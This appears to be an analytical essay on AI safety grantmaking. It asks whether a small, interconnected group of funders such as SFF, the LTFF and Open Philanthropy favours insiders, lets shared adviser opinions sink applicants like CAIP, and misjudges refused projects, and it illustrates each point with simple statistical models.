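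Close ties to a funder could hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from evaluating Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, because of a conflict of interest, which he believes cost it a decent amount of money. For most applicants, the ideal was to be known and trusted without being anyone's close associate. Mowshowitz suggested hiring people to do a preliminary investigation of every applicant before the recommenders began, so that the recommenders would rely less on what they had already heard.

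A fund can favour people it knows even if it tries to be fair. Suppose proposals have an average value of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a fund supports those it expects to be worth more than 1. Its errors in judging proposals have a standard deviation of 0.5 for applicants it knows and 1 for strangers. Because its impressions of strangers are less reliable, a careful fund moves its estimates for them further towards the average.

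| True value of the proposal | Chance of funding if the fund knows the applicant | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (should get money) | 69% | 31% |
| 0.5 (should not) | 7% | 7% |

A strong applicant who is a stranger to the fund is less than half as likely to get a grant as an equally strong acquaintance, while a weak acquaintance gains no advantage. The remedy is to spend more time on each application, as Kagan wanted. If the fund were instead lowering its bar for friends, extra time wouldn't help, and the fund would need different people or stricter rules.

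A fund could check whether it favors insiders by comparing how projects turned out for the least convincing insiders and the least convincing outsiders it funded. If the insiders' projects turned out worse, the fund probably held them to a lower standard. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, although in 2023 Linch ranked evaluating old LTFF grants above giving applicants more feedback.

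Insiders also influence which applicants enter SFF's grant rounds. Anyone can apply, but an applicant secures a place in the round by first winning a quick grant from one of about 40 speculators, who have separate budgets. SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, so nearly every organisation the recommenders considered already had an insider's support. But an applicant needs only one speculator's support, which makes entry much less restrictive than if a single committee decided.

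However, one participant in an online discussion of a $50,000 SFF grant argued that it was weak evidence of effective altruists' opinions, since many recommenders have little connection to the movement and any of them can make a grant alone. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's account, because SFF picks new recommenders for each round, and a different panel could have produced a very different list. He noticed that one other recommender in 2021 shared many of his concerns about the movement, but most didn't.

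### A count of grantmakers' backgrounds

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, published a rough census of the people who make AI safety grants. He read LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF to see whether they had experience in philanthropy outside effective altruism.

He found six people with any experience at mainstream charities. One had been a mainstream head of fundraising for a decade. Three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff, and two had briefly held jobs that seemed unrelated to grants. As far as he could tell, nobody on the AI safety teams had ever been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. In an earlier part of his series, he estimated that the teams had four people with academic-style backgrounds for every political advocate.

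He had a large personal stake, since all five funders had refused to support CAIP, which had run out of money and stopped operating. He had also spent five years helping run grant competitions for homelessness services, where independent judges scored applications against published criteria, and he wanted AI safety funders to hire people who knew that method. His background may have influenced what he chose to count, but other people can check the count itself. They might get a somewhat different answer, since profiles leave things out and some of SFF's recommenders are anonymous. He also gave no total for the staff he examined, so readers can't work out what percentage the six represent.

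He sent the funders a draft a week before publication. Several people offered corrections, but he thought none of them changed his main point. The replies he quotes mostly defend the way funders work. One LTFF manager didn't believe that any functional fund had formal grantmaking criteria, and said the LTFF deliberately included people with different principles. Another had once suggested scoring projects by how much they reduced the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that this was too difficult to estimate accurately. A grantmaker also worried that applicants would chase published targets, for example by holding lots of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

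The census shows that these funders recruit from a narrow pool, as Kagan had also said of the LTFF, but it doesn't show that they agree with each other. Habryka and Luke Muehlhauser came from the same movement, yet they argued in public for days about what Open Philanthropy's refusals meant. Still, people with similar training may overlook the same things, and consulting each other can't correct a mistake they all make.

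Written criteria would also help outsiders more than insiders, because insiders can find out informally at conferences what grantmakers hope to see, while outsiders have only the website. CAIP's head said he started hiring in 2023 without knowing how many meetings, press mentions or changes to bills his donors expected for $2M, and that he might have turned down the work if he had known.

### The LTFF and policy projects

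An older complaint concerns which advisers a funder listens to. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022), Sam Hilton, posting as weeatquince, argued that the LTFF invited policy projects to apply and then almost never funded them. Hilton knew of five applicants who had seemed competent but were not funded: three groups that wanted to start think tanks, one that planned a mass campaign, and someone at an established think tank. The fund's reports showed one grant for influencing policy, made in 2019 to Hilton's own project. Hilton had applied again since then, and so was also an interested party.

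Some applicants said the fund told them it saw serious risks but couldn't specify them. Others heard that an anonymous person had vetoed their project. Hilton feared that if a fund asked several outside experts with very different views and let any one of them block a grant, it would fund almost nothing. If each expert independently blocked 30% of good projects, 49% would get past two experts but only 17% would get past five.

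Bergal spoke for herself, not for the whole fund. She said the fund regularly paid for policy research and had made three grants in the previous year for work with policymakers, two of them to new projects. Her bar for work with policymakers was much higher. Such projects could promote harmful policies, turn an issue into a party-political fight, or make people who care about the long-term future look incompetent. They could also take up a role that a better group would have filled. She didn't remember rejecting any that seemed to have a huge upside.

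On borderline cases, she relied heavily on people who already worked in policy. They knew things she didn't, and a botched project could damage their own work, so she thought they had a legitimate interest in the decision. But she said they disagreed a surprising amount about which projects were good, so it made a big difference whom she asked.

That admission is the best evidence in the exchange for a closed circle, even though she offered it as a caveat. If advisers disagree and the fund chooses them privately, an applicant's chances depend partly on a choice that the applicant can't see. The advisers may also be judging a potential rival. Habryka said the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts, so vetoes are unlikely to accumulate as Hilton described, but each expert's opinion matters more. He confirmed that a negative view from a policy expert usually meant no grant. The fund's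 own managers followed a more generous rule, generally supporting a project if one of them was excited and nobody had a very strong objection.

Another commenter thought effective altruist funders exaggerated the danger, because changing a law requires support from officials, politicians and interest groups, who reject many bad ideas. He also pointed to a recent congressional campaign on effective altruist themes that had not made the subject partisan, despite its big Democratic donors. In his experience, funders rarely asked what would happen if they did nothing and someone worse got the policymaker's attention. Somebody with inside knowledge of AI policy grants agreed with Bergal.

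Another commenter suggested two easy improvements. The fund could ask its advisers whether they minded being named, and it could let people volunteer to advise. Volunteers would bring in views from people the managers don't know, although the fund would still have to decide whose advice to trust.

### Whether one bad opinion follows an applicant

CAIP is the best-documented case of an applicant being turned down everywhere, because its head published the letters. On the numbers used earlier, five independent refusals on the merits would cut the chance that a proposal is good from 30% to under 1%, but five refusals that all reflected one person's opinion would cut it only to 16%.

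The funders gave different explanations. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and its lobbying record. It also said money for lobbying organisations was especially scarce. Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work but that Longview's donors had better options. The LTFF sent a standard letter, and one of its managers later said he was worried that CAIP was blurring its message about extinction to gain influence. Macroscopic said it had discussed the request with "some of our grantmaking advisors". An SFF recommender wrote, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me."

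The last two letters show that advisers' opinions carried weight, but not that the same advisers spoke to every funder. One possible channel was an LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP until February 2024 and doubted that political advocacy was promising. CAIP's head repeatedly asked him for specific criticisms but never got them in writing. The published letters don't show whether he took part in the LTFF's decision or talked to other funders. Funders who disagreed with CAIP's approach could have written these five letters without consulting each other.

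Other cases suggest that applicants refused by one funder can often still get money from another. Linch says that many of the applicants in the nine anonymised cases later got money from other grantmakers or private donors, and one of the groups on Hilton's list later got money from FTX. These funders either hadn't heard the objection or didn't accept it. That is a good outcome for an applicant whose minor warning signs came to nothing, but a bad one if the person with faked data was among those who got money.

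The evidence suggests that opinions about applicants pass between some funders but not others. An applicant who loses the confidence of a few well-connected people probably loses several funders at once, especially for policy work, where generalists depend on the same few specialists. Nobody has counted how often this happens, and applicants can't easily tell whether it has happened to them because they seldom see what funders say about them.

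### The case for a small group

Funders can share some information only within a small group. A person who reports harassment by a project leader may agree to warn three funders, but not a channel whose membership changes every month. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak is 10% with five recipients and 64% with 50. If a funder admitted everyone for the sake of fairness, people would soon stop sharing such reports with it. This justifies limiting who hears a serious allegation, but not keeping the same people in charge of ordinary judgements about research quality.

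SFF also deliberately guards against consensus among the funders by giving money to projects that most of its panel wouldn't choose. In 2025, about a third of its grants had the support of only one track. The participant who defended the $50,000 grant preferred this arrangement because outsiders treat a grant from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy as an endorsement, which makes it harder for those funders to take a chance on something controversial.

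Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has asked for competition. In October 2025 it admitted that AISTOF had acted earlier than it had on technical safety research, and added that other funders "can correct our blind spots and make new bets." It thought there were very likely important gaps for them to fill, and was glad that AISTOF and Longview advised donors independently.

An organisation trying to protect its influence probably wouldn't publish this. But in the same article, Coefficient offers advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year. A donor who follows its recommendations adds money and can fund groups that Good Ventures avoids, but won't catch what Coefficient's own research misses. AISTOF could, because it had reached its own conclusions.

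The newer funders differ in the same way. Manifund's table lists five funders with zero or no figure for 2025 that expect to give about $416M in 2026, 22% of the total. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation again accounts for $250M of that. Some of the five bring both new money and new decision-makers. Astralis says it has well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant, and takes no money from the big AI companies. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has promised €50M to his fund over three to seven years.

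Others have closer ties to the old group. BlueDot received $25.6M from Coefficient in 2025 and has taken over Coefficient's programme for career changers. Lightcone Commons has familiar donors and several familiar evaluators, though most of its evaluators have no other grantmaking role that Manifund mentions. In August 2026 an outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that he and his colleagues "regularly advise new funds entering the space". New funders save a lot of time this way and avoid repeating others' mistakes, but they may also absorb the managers' opinions of particular people before forming their own.

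### Refusals that proved right or wrong

If the funders' shared judgement were poor, projects they refused should often succeed with other people's money. A few did, including Manifold, which ACX Grants backed and an effective altruist programme in the Bahamas turned down. Austin Chen admits that Manifold looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to ACX Grants. The LTFF later funded it too, and Bergal counts that among the fund's great public grants. News of the refusal had evidently not spread far, or had not persuaded people. Caution would also have had a downside in the case of Linch's applicant with the minor warning signs.

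Clear failures are harder to find. The donors who wrongly assumed that the LTFF would approve certain projects never reported how those projects turned out. Hilton didn't say what the group with FTX money achieved. CAIP's closure doesn't show that its work failed, because a group that nobody will fund has to close however good its work is.

This shortage is weak evidence of how common failures are, because people choose which stories to tell. Founders enjoy describing the investors who turned them down. A donor who ignored a warning and regretted it has no reason to say so, and the funder who gave the warning usually can't reveal it. Linch also picked the anonymised cases partly because they were interesting or carried a risk of harm, and outsiders can't check them.

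Suppose funders refuse 100 projects, and 20 of them find money elsewhere. Of those 20, five succeed and 15 fail. If people hear about 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will on average hear of three successes and one or two failures. It will seem that about two thirds of the refused projects that found other funding did well, when the true share is a quarter. Nobody will learn how the 80 projects that never got money would have done, even if some would have been excellent.

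A fund could get a fairer picture from its own files. It could pick 50 refused applications at random from three years ago, find out which projects went ahead, and ask somebody who doesn't know the original scores to judge the results. This would count failures as carefully as successes, though the fund would learn nothing about projects that never started.
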